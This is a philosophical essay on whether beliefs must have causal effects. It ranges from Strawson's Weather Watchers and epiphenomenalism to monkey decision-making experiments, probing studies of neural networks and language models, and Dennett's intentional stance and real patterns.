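In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley takes the main target of the Weather Watchers story to be the view that wanting is a disposition to act, and thinks the story succeeds against it. People want many things they believe they cannot influence, such as a win for their team or a sunny weekend. A mother may want her child to apologise without being told to, so anything she did to bring the apology about would spoil it. Milligan imagines a man whose close friend has written a paper arguing that some strange stuff on a distant planet is really water. The man wants his friend to be right, so he wants the stuff to be water, although he has no interest in the planet and cannot change what is on it.

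Not everyone would count these as desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the action-based theory of desire as the most widely held. On its more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Supporters of this theory can say that the man with the friend has only a wish. They could say the same of the Weather Watchers, which would make step 2 half wrong.

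The same reply does not work well against the creatures' beliefs. Even if the Weather Watcher only wishes for a dry evening, it still expects a wet one, gives up that expectation when the wind turns, and infers what else must be true if the rain stays away. These are ordinary functions of belief and none requires movement, whereas the best-known function of desire is to get the creature to act.

Roughley gives a further reason to think that belief is harder to remove than desire. He asks why feeling should be any more essential to wanting than action is, and imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, which have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. They still set standards for the weather, such as "let it be dry", and note whether the weather meets them. Roughley thinks this is the core of wanting, though he admits that we might not use the everyday word for it. But he says that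 creatures without the capacity to believe could not want anything, because wanting something to be the case requires some idea of what it is for things to be the case. He thinks wanting therefore depends on believing, and that the reverse is arguably not true.

This shows only that if the Disaffected Weather Watchers want anything, they also believe things. It doesn't show that they want or believe anything. Beliefs lead to action only in combination with desires, so a creature with no desires wouldn't act even if it were physically able to. If the Watchers had beliefs but no desires, a defender of the causal requirement could say that their beliefs were capable of guiding action and lacked only a desire to combine with. Strawson's argument about belief is therefore strongest if his argument about desire also succeeds.

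### Moving the requirement inside the mind

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, agrees with Strawson that the Weather Watchers have beliefs. His dispositional view allows this because the cluster of dispositions that goes with a belief is not only behavioural, and a believer need only fit it well enough. For the belief that it will rain this evening, the cluster would include:

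- *Behavioural dispositions*, such as a readiness to take an umbrella or to say "yes" if someone asks about rain.
- *Phenomenal dispositions*, which are dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised by a dry evening or saying silently to oneself that it is going to rain.
- *Cognitive dispositions*, which are dispositions to enter other mental states, for instance by concluding that the ground will be wet tomorrow.

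No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for having a belief. The Weather Watchers lack the behavioural dispositions but have the phenomenal and cognitive ones. Schwitzgebel says that if they lacked those too, there would be no reason to regard them as believing anything.

Schwitzgebel also thinks that the Weather Watchers and the super-spartans have an excuse for not behaving. Dispositions show themselves only when other things are equal. Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, but if speaking would set off a bomb, his silence is no evidence against the belief. Schwitzgebel treats physical incapacity as the same sort of excuse, and he excuses the super-spartans because they have contrary interests. This seems too generous to the Weather Watchers. On his own account, whether we excuse a failure depends partly on how wide a range of circumstances it covers. Joe will talk about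 his beer once the bomb is gone, but a Weather Watcher will not behave in any circumstances it ever meets. It is safer to say that the creature's inner dispositions fit the cluster of dispositions associated with the belief well enough without the behavioural ones. Schwitzgebel can say this too, though he leaves it to judgement how close the fit must be.

The Weather Watchers' beliefs therefore do cause something. Suppose we made the one worrying about the cloud believe that the evening would be dry, without changing how the cloud looked to it. It would stop feeling uneasy, and a dry evening would no longer surprise it. By the intervention test, its original belief causes the unease and the surprise. If Strawson's argument works, it shows that a belief need not be able to affect behaviour, but a belief may still have to be able to affect something in the believer's mind.

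Functionalists can accept this weaker demand, but it will create a problem for some of them. Schwitzgebel explains that functionalists typically hope to define all mental states together, without using any mental terms, by linking the whole network of states to inputs and outputs described in physical terms. The Weather Watchers have inputs but no outputs. A functionalist can still separate the belief that it will rain from the hope that it will, because the belief ought to change with the evidence and the hope need not. But without outputs, other ways of labelling a Weather Watcher's states may fit equally well. Schwitzgebel avoids the problem because he takes conscious experiences as basic and does not try to define the mental in other terms.

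### Must a believer have experiences?

The Weather Watcher differs from the sealed rain counter in two important ways. Its beliefs have far more varied effects on its other states, and it has conscious experiences. Either difference might explain why people are willing to say that it has beliefs, and we can't tell which from the story.

Strawson defines a mental being as one that is capable of experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that being. He holds that only mental beings can have mental properties, so nothing incapable of experience can believe anything. But a belief does not have to be an experience. Though a man named Louis may have no experiences during a dreamless sleep, we would ordinarily say that he still believes that water is wet. Strawson can count this belief as mental because Louis is capable of experience.

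Strawson compares people with machines that sort shapes. The simplest has a round hole and a square hole, and each shape falls through the hole that fits it. Another uses a light sensor. People can sort circles from squares too, but we are inclined to say that the ability involves the mind only in people. Strawson also considers a machine that gives kind answers to personal questions. He thinks we are strongly inclined to say that it is not really kind, because there is nobody there to be kind.

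Strawson says he is setting out an intuition, not giving an argument. He admits that it has an awkward consequence if we count the unconscious processes behind our own vision as mental. We would then have to deny that the processes in a creature with no experience were mental, even if they were as similar to ours as they could possibly be. He calls this combination rather unstable. He thinks the choice of how to use the word "mental" matters little, since people who disagree about it can agree on all the facts.

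The rain counter that opens an umbrella meets the behavioural requirement but presumably not the experience requirement, since it acts on the world without experiencing anything. The Weather Watchers meet only the experience requirement, because they have experiences but cannot act. To find out how much experience contributes to our judgement about them, we can imagine a creature with the same roots but no experiences, whose inner states respond to the clouds and to one another exactly as a Weather Watcher's do. Strawson would have to say that this creature believes nothing, while a functionalist who had given up on behaviour would say that it has all the same beliefs as a Weather Watcher. Neither answer is as obvious as the judgement that a Weather Watcher has beliefs. This suggests that the Weather Watchers example is persuasive partly because the creatures have feelings, so a functionalist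 who thinks that experience is irrelevant to belief should be careful about relying on the example.

### Patients who cannot respond

Evidence from patients is less tidy than a thought experiment, but it depends less on our intuitions about invented species. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem leaves a person awake and aware but unable to speak or move their limbs. Most people with the condition can still blink or move their eyes up and down. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking his left eyelid while an assistant recited the alphabet. His beliefs still affected the world, since they ended up in print. But it would be strange to think he would have stopped believing things if he had lost the use of that eyelid.

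Other patients with brain injuries give no visible sign of following instructions. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024), Bodien, Allanson and colleagues studied 353 adults with disorders of consciousness at six centres in several countries. On a standard bedside scale, 241 made no observable response to spoken commands and 112 did. The researchers then gave patients mental tasks, such as imagining that they were playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and looked for brain activity that changed with the instructions. They recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages at the scalp, or both.

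The researchers detected command-following with fMRI or EEG in 60 of the 241 patients who had not responded to commands at the bedside (25%), and in only 43 of the 112 who had (38%). Since those 112 had shown that they could follow commands, the tests evidently miss many people who can. A patient with a negative result may therefore still understand what people say. The 25% is not an estimate for all unresponsive patients, because the researchers studied patients who were available to them, not a random sample. Also, 65% of the participants had only fMRI or only EEG data, and the centres did not all use the same methods.

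Following an instruction is not quite the same as having a belief, although it is hard to see how someone could keep imagining tennis on request without believing that somebody had asked. An earlier study, *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, 2010), came closer to testing for beliefs. The researchers asked one patient six yes-or-no questions about matters such as his father's name. He was to imagine playing tennis for one answer and moving around a familiar place for the other. His brain activity matched the correct answer to five of the questions, and the researchers detected no response to the sixth. Presumably his belief about his father's name affected which activity he imagined, which in turn affected the scan.

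Unlike Weather Watchers, these patients used to be ordinary agents, and their injuries may have blocked their dispositions to act without removing them. They also do something when they imagine tennis on request, even if nobody can see it without a scanner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Strawson's creatures without dispositions to act might include real people who lost those dispositions through injury, but neither study shows that any of its patients has lost them.

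They do give good support to the idea that a belief can be outwardly inert. On a day without a scanner, the man's belief about his father could affect his other thoughts but nothing that his family or doctors could observe. On the day of the study, it also affected a computer screen. Whether we call it outwardly inert that day depends on whether we include the scanner in his surroundings, just as the answer for the rain counter depended on which variables we listed.

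The studies offer no such support for wholly inert variables, because researchers can detect a patient's state by these methods only if it affects brain activity. If a state in the man's brain had no later effects there, the recordings would have been the same without it.

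## States that influence nothing later in the system

The beliefs of the Weather Watchers and of the patients still had effects inside the believer. The copy register in the rain counter copies the count every evening but has no such effects. It is exactly as accurate as the count, so anyone who thinks a belief only has to track the world ought to accept the register's state as a belief.

### Premises, memories and reports

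People reason from their beliefs. A woman who believes that the market closes when it rains, and then sees rain, concludes that the market is closed. In the box, the second register holds a 1 whenever the count is above zero, whatever the copy holds. Someone who saw only a 3 in the copy and a 1 in the second register could take the 1 for a conclusion from the 3. But if she set the copy to −5, the second register would still hold 1. The copy's number supports the conclusion only in the way that a sentence in an unopened book may support what the book's owner thinks, without having led to it.

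The copy can't be a memory either, although it sometimes looks like one. If the rain sensor fails and sends nothing for a week, the copy will show 3 every evening, but only because the count stays at 3 and is copied again each night. A man who has forgotten his childhood address and hears it again from his sister knows what he used to know, but he hasn't remembered it. Remembering requires his earlier knowledge to contribute to what he knows now.

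The copy also cannot cause a report. A display connected to the count would show 3 whenever the copy held 3, but it would still show 3 if someone changed the copy. If an engineer connected the display to the copy instead, the copy would no longer be completely inert. If she opened the box and read the copy with a meter, the copy would affect the meter but still nothing in the box.

Accuracy does not seem enough to make the copy a belief if nobody can reason from it, remember it or report it. Tree rings are often wide after wet years and narrow after dry ones, but few people would call them beliefs about rainfall.

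### A spot of light moving along a wall

The copy looks more like a thinker over several evenings than on any one of them. Suppose it holds 3 on Monday, 4 on Tuesday and 5 on Wednesday. An observer using the translation that turned a count of 3 into "89% sure the climate is wet" would say that the copy is 89% sure, then 94%, then 97%. Each figure is the correct revision of the one before, given another wet day, so something in the box can appear to be growing more confident for good reasons.

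The American philosopher Wesley Salmon's distinction between causal processes and pseudo-processes explains the problem with states that influence nothing later in the system. Salmon used the word "process" broadly, for a billiard ball, a pulse of light travelling from a star, or a shadow moving across a wall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes*, philosophers who study such cases have mainly tried to draw this distinction. In a pseudo-process, such as a moving shadow or spot of light, one stage follows another in an orderly way, but no stage produces the next.

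Pruss (2007), in *Processes, Marks and Light-Spots*, contrasts a river with the disc of light that a rotating spotlight sends along a wall. Salmon's test is to make a mark at one point and see whether it appears further on. Dye poured into the river colours the water downstream. If someone holds a piece of red glass against the wall as the disc passes, the disc turns red there but is white again a moment later, because the light at each point comes from the lamp, not from the disc's previous position. The disc can even move faster than light without breaking any law of physics, since nothing travels along the surface it crosses. If a lamp turned once a second, its spot would sweep across a screen as far away as the Moon at about eight times the speed of light.

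The mark has to be local. A red lens on the lamp would redden the disc at every later position, but only by changing the source. If someone fitted the lens just as the disc passed the red glass, the redness would last and might be wrongly attributed to the glass. So the test has to depend on what the glass would have done by itself, with the lamp unchanged.

The copy fails this test because a number changed by hand is overwritten by the next evening, whereas the count would carry the change forward. The count's history is a causal process and the copy's is a pseudo-process, even though the two lists of numbers are identical. Some of the mathematics of attributed beliefs checks only whether a system's states track the right probabilities, so it cannot distinguish the copy from the count.

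This doesn't quite settle whether Monday's copy is a belief. A stage of a pseudo-process can have effects of other kinds, as the disc of light does when it warms the wall, and a belief could perhaps last a single evening. But Salmon's test does rule out that the copy changes its mind or reasons from one opinion to another. On the strictest version of epiphenomenalism, where mental events have no effects even on each other, people don't do these things either. When a man thinks of rain and then of his umbrella, his brain produces both thoughts, and the first has no part in producing the second.

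### The self-stultification argument

Doctors in the late nineteenth century used "epiphenomenon" for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Epiphenomenalists think that mental events accompany brain activity in this way. Robinson, who defends the view, treats as most powerful the objection that epiphenomenalists could not know their own minds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he states it for someone who says "I am in terrible pain", and he warns that an argument about experiences may not carry over fully to beliefs. A version for belief would start with someone like Maria, who believes that it will rain and says so.

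1. Maria's belief has no physical effects, so it does not cause her to say that she has it.
2. So she would have said the same thing without the belief.
3. What someone would have said whether or not it was true is worthless as evidence, to her as well as to her listeners.
4. So what Maria says about her belief does not express knowledge of it.

If the argument works for Maria, it also works for an epiphenomenalist who says he believes in epiphenomenalism. A being with the same brain but no mental life would defend the theory in the same words. The theory might still be true, but its supporters could not know they believed it, which is why the objection is called "self-stultification".

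Step 1 follows from the theory, because speaking is a physical event. Step 3 is hard to deny, since a fuel gauge that always points to "full" is useless even when the tank is full. Step 2 is the weak one. A coming storm doesn't cause the barometer to fall, but it doesn't follow that the barometer would have fallen without a storm coming. Critics can avoid step 2 by assuming outright that nobody can know about a mental event unless that event caused the knowledge, but Robinson denies that too.

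### Robinson's common-cause reply

People who touch a hot stove sometimes pull their hand away before they feel any pain. In such cases, the burn causes both the movement and the pain, but the pain comes too late to cause the movement. Robinson thinks that a brain event could similarly cause both Maria's belief and her statement. If it does, and nothing else would have caused either, she would not have made the statement unless she had recently had the belief. He thinks this is enough for her statement to convey knowledge of the belief.

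To support this, Robinson considers the rival view that beliefs do cause brain events. On that view, Maria's belief causes one brain event, which causes another, which leads her to speak. The belief causes the last brain event only indirectly, and no one could tell from that event alone whether a belief was among its more distant causes. But on both views, the event would not be happening if the belief had not occurred, and Robinson sees no reason why knowledge should require more than that.

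In the notation for the barometer, his position is that

$$P(\text{belief} \mid \text{statement}) \approx 1, \qquad P(\text{statement} \mid do(\text{no belief})) = P(\text{statement}).$$

Maria's statement is a reliable sign of the belief, yet she would still make it if the belief were removed and her brain left unchanged. Step 2 is true if it means the equation on the right, but then step 3 does not follow, because a reliable sign is not worthless.

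Robinson is right that we can know about things that have not affected us. A sailor who sees the barometer fall on Monday may know that a storm is coming on Tuesday, though that storm cannot have caused the reading. But the sailor knows this because people have often seen storms follow low readings, and those earlier storms did affect them. Inert beliefs affect nobody, so nobody can have checked in this way that they accompany certain brain events.

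Michael Pauen (2006) made a similar objection about experiences. Even if we always know what we are experiencing at the moment, we have to remember earlier experiences to establish a law connecting brain events with experiences. If experiences have no effects, our memories would be the same even if those earlier experiences had been different or had never happened. Alexander Staudacher (2006) compared this to the challenge to prove that one is not a brain in a vat. No one can meet that challenge, but physicists do their work without meeting it. The dispute is now partly about who bears the burden of proof. *Self-Stultification Objection*, a 2014 paper, tries to return it to Robinson, who had argued for three decades that rival theories of mind were no better off.

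Staudacher's comparison helps only someone who already has a reason to think that the inert states exist. People who think pain is inert can point to how it feels. David Chalmers goes further and says that an experience is part of the belief that one is having it, so the belief can be justified without a causal link. Neither argument helps much with an ordinary belief, such as the belief that there is a church in Nice, because a person usually has it without feeling anything.

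The brain event is also a better candidate for Maria's belief. It responds to the clouds, combines with her other states, and leads her to bring in the washing and say that it will rain. An epiphenomenalist has to say that her belief is something else, which accompanies these events but contributes nothing to them. That is like saying that the copy is the box's belief and the count only causes it. Robinson himself notes that beliefs and desires are easy to understand in functional terms, whereas pains and tastes have long been a problem for functionalism. His reply shows that epiphenomenalism about belief need not defeat itself, but it gives no reason to identify the belief with anything other than the states that produce what Maria says and does.

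The self-stultification argument is also aimed at the claim that *every* belief is inert. A person with thousands of beliefs that have effects could presumably have one state like the copy among them. She could not report it, so someone else would have to find it.

### Signals that predict a monkey's decision

Long-tailed mice tend to have long-tailed offspring, but cutting off the parents' tails doesn't affect the offspring's tails, because the parents' genes produce the long tails in both generations. Shapiro and Sober (2007) used this example to show how an experiment can reveal that one effect of a common cause does not produce another. Neuroscientists apply the same logic when they silence brain activity that predicts what an animal will do and see whether the animal still does it.

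The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of a monkey's brain, is a much-studied case. When a monkey watches moving dots and has to decide which way they are going, many LIP neurons gradually raise or lower their firing rate as the evidence builds up, and the rate changes faster when the motion is stronger. Neurons that add up the evidence for a decision would be expected to behave this way. The middle temporal area (MT) responds to the direction of motion itself, and on the usual account it supplies the evidence that LIP adds up.

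Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested this account on two monkeys in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*. On each trial, a monkey kept its eyes still while a pattern moved for about a second, then looked at one of two targets to show which way it thought the pattern had moved. The researchers first measured how well neurons in MT and LIP predicted the choice when the motion was the same. Their measure, choice probability, is how often comparing a neuron's firing rates on two trials with different choices would correctly show which choice the monkey made on each. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

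They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and used electrodes to confirm that the neurons had stopped firing. Silencing MT in six sessions reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5%. In three of those sessions, the researchers moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover, and performance recovered. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced sensitivity by only 3.7%, which could easily have been chance, and did not make the monkeys favour either target.

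The neurons that best predicted the decision seemed to play no part in making it. Katz and colleagues suggested that the LIP signal might be feedback from a decision made elsewhere, or a by-product of long training. If so, LIP held an accurate running record of the evidence, but the monkey did not need that record to make its judgement.

Even if LIP activity had no effect on that one judgement, it affected other behaviour, so LIP was not just storing a copy. When the monkeys could freely choose either of two remembered targets, silencing LIP made them choose the one on the opposite side about 9% less often and made their eye movements to that side less accurate.

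A state can also have effects even if removing it changes nothing. If the umbrella over the roof had two motors, one connected to the count and one to the copy, and either could open it, the umbrella would still open on time when the copy went blank. But if someone set the copy to 40 during a drought, the umbrella would open when it otherwise would not have. A wholly inert variable would change nothing either when silenced or when set to a new value. An earlier study had stimulated LIP neurons electrically and found a small bias towards the choice that those neurons represented. Katz and colleagues replied that stimulation also activates connected areas, so the bias may not have come from LIP.

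The researchers also checked whether other brain areas were compensating for the silenced LIP. Performance did not change within or across sessions in a way that suggested compensation. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the side served by the silenced LIP, so that the other hemisphere could help less, and again found no clear effect. They acknowledged that other areas might still work in parallel with LIP and take over quickly.

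### Effects that appear and then fade

Later experiments made the first interpretation of these results much less secure. In the main experiment, Katz and colleagues had placed a target in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons covered, and they noted that nobody had yet placed the moving pattern there. In *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*, Zhou and Freedman (2019) argued that the earlier work had tested only how the animal decides where to move, not how it evaluates what it sees. They found that the region does play a causal role in these decisions. *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making* (2025) describes LIP's role as mainly evaluating what the animal sees.

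Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, found that silencing the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) on one side of the brain affected even choices between targets. They tested four monkeys. Two judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two flashes came first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target opposite the silenced side less often than before. In sessions with a clear bias, they were at first right only about 60% of the time when the correct target was opposite the silenced side, and 80 to 100% of the time when it was on the same side.

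The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost gone by the 500th. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. Recordings showed that the neurons stayed silent throughout, so they had not recovered. Two of the monkeys still strongly preferred a treat on the unaffected side when the researchers tested them at the end. Other parts of the brain had apparently learned to make the decision without the silenced neurons.

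Jeurissen and colleagues silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had, and they think the smaller injections may have left enough working neurons for compensation to be faster and harder to see. This is plausible but not proven, because the tasks also differed. Jeurissen and colleagues (2022) also found a reliable bias towards one side but inconsistent effects on the monkeys' sensitivity. Still, because other neurons may compensate, a null result after silencing cannot establish that a brain area was idle. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, still start from the view that LIP is where the brain adds up evidence for a decision.

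A more promising example comes from brain tissue that receives information about a decision but can no longer send any. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 14 sessions of recordings from four monkeys, two recorded in MT and two in V4, an area that responds to shape. Muscimol stopped the neurons from firing, and so from passing signals on, but it did not abolish the local field potential, a voltage that largely reflects the inputs to a patch of brain. Hou and colleagues could therefore test whether the inputs still predicted the monkey's choice once the outputs had stopped.

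Some signals still predicted the choice after the drug. Between 30 and 70 cycles a second, the choice probability was 0.526 before the drug and 0.521 after it. Between 70 and 150 cycles a second, it fell from 0.521 to 0.501, which is about chance. Hou and colleagues conclude that the slower signal does not help cause the decision, but that the faster one may.

These effects are tiny, though the difference between the two bands is clear. While the drug was working, the slower signal was much like the copy, because it carried information about the decision that the local neurons could not pass on. That doesn't establish that the signal does nothing in an undrugged brain, where the same inputs reach neurons that can fire. Hou and colleagues also allow that it may reflect activity shared with other areas that do help the monkey decide. So the experiment shows that information about a decision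 can be present in an area that can't pass it on, but not that this normally happens in healthy brains.

### Reading a neural network and changing it

Artificial neural networks are easier to test. A researcher can read and change any number inside one, and unlike the monkeys, the network doesn't keep learning during the experiment. To find out what information a network holds, researchers often use a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some property from the network's activations. Activations are the numbers inside the network as it handles an input. A probe is like the engineer's meter on the copy. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe can be accurate even if later parts of the network never use the property.

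To find out whether a network's internal states affect its output, one has to change the activations and watch the output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts a 2021 study in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues used a probe to locate information about a property, removed that information, and measured how much worse the network did. They found that how well a probe can read a property doesn't always match how much the property matters to the task.

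Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give an especially clear example. They trained a 12-layer image network to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, until it made no mistakes. The network processes each image as a set of patches, with an extra summary token that gathers information from all of them. They used probes to read the total count from individual patches and from the summary token. They also copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another to see whether the answer changed.

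In the last layers, a probe could read the total with over 90% accuracy from a patch containing a shape, yet replacing that patch's activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on such patches, but replacing a patch's activations could change the answer from "one" to "two". Replacements in the last layers probably had no effect because the summary token had stopped taking in information from the patches by then. In a standard network of this design, the answer comes from the summary token alone, so whatever the patches hold after the final layer cannot affect it. This is about as close as a working system comes to the copy register, though the experiment covered only one small network and 20 sets of images.

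The result is less clear for a language model's distinction between true and false statements. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, a preprint mostly by school students, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer falsely and removed small components of its activations. Removing components that both a truth probe and the model's answer depended on changed up to 27% of answers. Removing components that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When the researchers chose the components using half of the statements and tested them on the rest, the first two figures were 12.2% and 8.5%, so the components that mattered mainly to the probe still affected answers, though less.

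If researchers want to say that a language model believes something, an accurate probe is therefore not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: what it represents as true is mostly true, on questions where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it is consistent across logically related sentences and different wordings.
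- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way for different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it in producing its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein adopt the "use" standard because common-sense psychology and decision theory both treat beliefs as guides to action. They also want beliefs to help explain why a model succeeds, and a representation the model doesn't use can't help explain that. The patches in the last layers of the counting network would fail this standard, while those in the middle layers would pass it but do badly on accuracy, so use alone isn't enough for belief.

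The "use" standard is stricter than the wider question requires, because it demands an effect on output, which a Weather Watcher's belief never has. If the standard required only that *some* later state depend on the representation, the Weather Watcher's belief and the sealed count would meet it, and the copy would still fail. Herrmann and Levinstein have a practical reason for the stricter version, since they want to find representations that would help people predict and correct what a model produces. They also point out that many accounts of belief do not require an internal representation of truth.

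## Beliefs as attributions made by an interpreter

Interpretationists think that having a belief consists in being correctly interpretable as having it. In their view, believing something is more like owning twenty books or having a good sense of style, which are facts about a person but not about her parts, than like containing a stored sentence. The experiments on monkeys and neural networks looked inside a system for a state that carries information and has some effect, which is the right way to look for beliefs if beliefs are inner parts.

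In *The Nature of Believing*, Hunter develops the comparison between believing and owning, though he is not defending interpretationism. If Ingrid owns twenty books, we can count the books, but it makes little sense to ask whether she has one owning of twenty books or twenty separate ownings. If Jones believes that the 504 streetcar stops at Garden Avenue, it would be odd to ask how many believings of this she has, as we might ask how many lungs she has. Hunter concludes that believing is a quality of a person, like being tall, and not an item inside her. Representationalists can reply that a mind that stores sentences could store the same one twice, even if it sounds odd to say so. So the way we talk about believing doesn't prove that beliefs are not inner items, but it removes one reason for assuming that they are.

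### A phone call and a bottle of wine

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, presents the intentional stance as one of three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use what the thing is made of and the laws of nature, as a cook does who knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will do what its design is meant to make it do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though if someone pumps it full of liquid helium, we have to go back to physics. The intentional stance ignores the details of the design too. It has four steps:

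1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs.

For the second step, Dennett's working rule is to credit the agent with all the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. A guest at a party could easily learn the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, but we don't assume he has, because it doesn't matter to him. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool may rightly believe that he seems to see one and that he is sitting less than a yard away. We start by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, so that it believes everything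 that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. We then lower our expectations as the facts require.

In Dennett's example, an observer hears Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She greets someone as "dear", asks whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. Dennett doesn't spell out the observer's reasoning, but it might go like this. The observer treats the caller as a rational agent. The caller ought to believe that his wife is expecting a guest and wants wine, and he ought to know where he lives and where to find a shop. He presumably wants to arrive safely and wants the dinner to go well. So he will stop at a shop and then drive home. The observer predicts that a car will pull into the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle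 in a paper bag.

Dennett then imagines a Martian who makes the same prediction by physics alone. The Martian has to calculate, among a vast number of other things, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. He can't see how the observer made the prediction without this information. According to Dennett, a Martian who ignored beliefs and desires would be missing something objective. For example, when a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, countless other movements of his fingers and vocal cords would have had the same effect on the market. Someone who predicts only the actual movements doesn't see what the alternatives have in common.

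Dennett therefore says that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail. We can choose whether to use the strategy, but whether it would work is a matter of fact. Mr Gardner has beliefs even when nobody is thinking about him, because an interpreter who used the strategy would predict his behaviour successfully. By this definition, even a thermostat has a handful of simple beliefs. Dennett thinks a person's beliefs differ from a thermostat's only in degree, although the difference is enormous.

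### Centres of gravity and hidden causes

Dennett borrowed two terms from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach to explain what beliefs are if they are not inner parts. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) quotes Dennett as saying that the beliefs we find from the intentional stance are *abstracta*, "calculation bound entities or logical constructs", and not *illata*, "posited theoretical entities". An illatum is something we infer because it would explain what we observe. For example, biologists inferred the existence of viruses before they had microscopes that could show them, and a virus has a location and effects of its own. An abstractum is something we define in terms of other facts, usually to make calculation easier.

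A centre of gravity is an abstractum. A hoop's centre of gravity lies in the empty space in the middle, so nobody could find it by taking the hoop apart. But there is a fact about where it is, and such facts let us predict when a leaning cupboard will fall over. The cupboard's centre of gravity isn't an extra thing that pulls it down. As Fred Dretske pointed out in an exchange with Dennett, the earth attracts every part of the moon, and the centre of gravity is only the point through which the combined force acts.

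Abstracta are easy to invent, so we need a way to tell which ones are worth taking seriously. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that fits around all the socks he has ever lost. This point exists in just the same sense as a centre of gravity, but it is useless. Dennett thinks centres of gravity deserve to be called real because they help us represent real forces. If beliefs are abstracta too, they deserve to be called real to the extent that they help us describe and predict what people do.

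An example that Stich takes from Dennett's earlier work shows that this implies little about what happens inside the system. An engineer builds two robots to behave like a woman called Mary. The first, Ruth, has internal processes that closely model Mary's. The second, Sally, gets from inputs to outputs by a different method, so her delays and slips may not match Mary's. Since all three perform the same actions, we can predict them equally well by attributing the same beliefs and desires to them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would object that delays and slips are the very evidence we use to learn how a mind works. They are right, but Dennett can reply that a question about Mary's beliefs is not a question about the machinery that makes her predictable.

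On this view, when the observer says the rain counter is "89% sure the climate is wet", the 89% doesn't move any part of the box, just as a hoop's centre of gravity doesn't push against any part of the hoop. The 89% could still be a poor abstract object, closer to the lost sock centre, if it doesn't help anyone predict what the box will do.

### Black bars in a noisy picture

Dennett uses six small pictures, or frames, to argue that helping us to predict is a stronger reason to call something real than it may seem. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which makes five black bars. It also added random noise, from 1% in the clearest frame to 50% in the worst. The bars are obvious in the clearest frame and visible but ragged in others, while at 50% the frame looks like pure static.

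Suppose someone wants to send one of these frames to a friend who must reproduce it exactly. She can always send one bit per dot, which takes 900 bits. For the clearest frame, she can use far fewer bits by sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions" and listing the nine or so dots that are wrong. Dennett says that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The idea comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one that has no description shorter than itself.

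The exceptions need some care. Giving the position of one dot among 900 takes ten bits, so at 10% noise, with about ninety wrong dots, a plain list of positions would save nothing. But there are better codes. If each dot has a probability $p$ of being wrong, independently of the others, the best possible code for the exceptions needs on average about $900\,H(p)$ bits, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

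For the noise levels in Dennett's frames, this gives:

| Dots that are wrong | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Stating the bar pattern takes a few more bits. The saving shrinks as the noise grows and disappears at 50%. Dennett says the frame with 50% noise no longer contains a pattern, even though the same program printed it.

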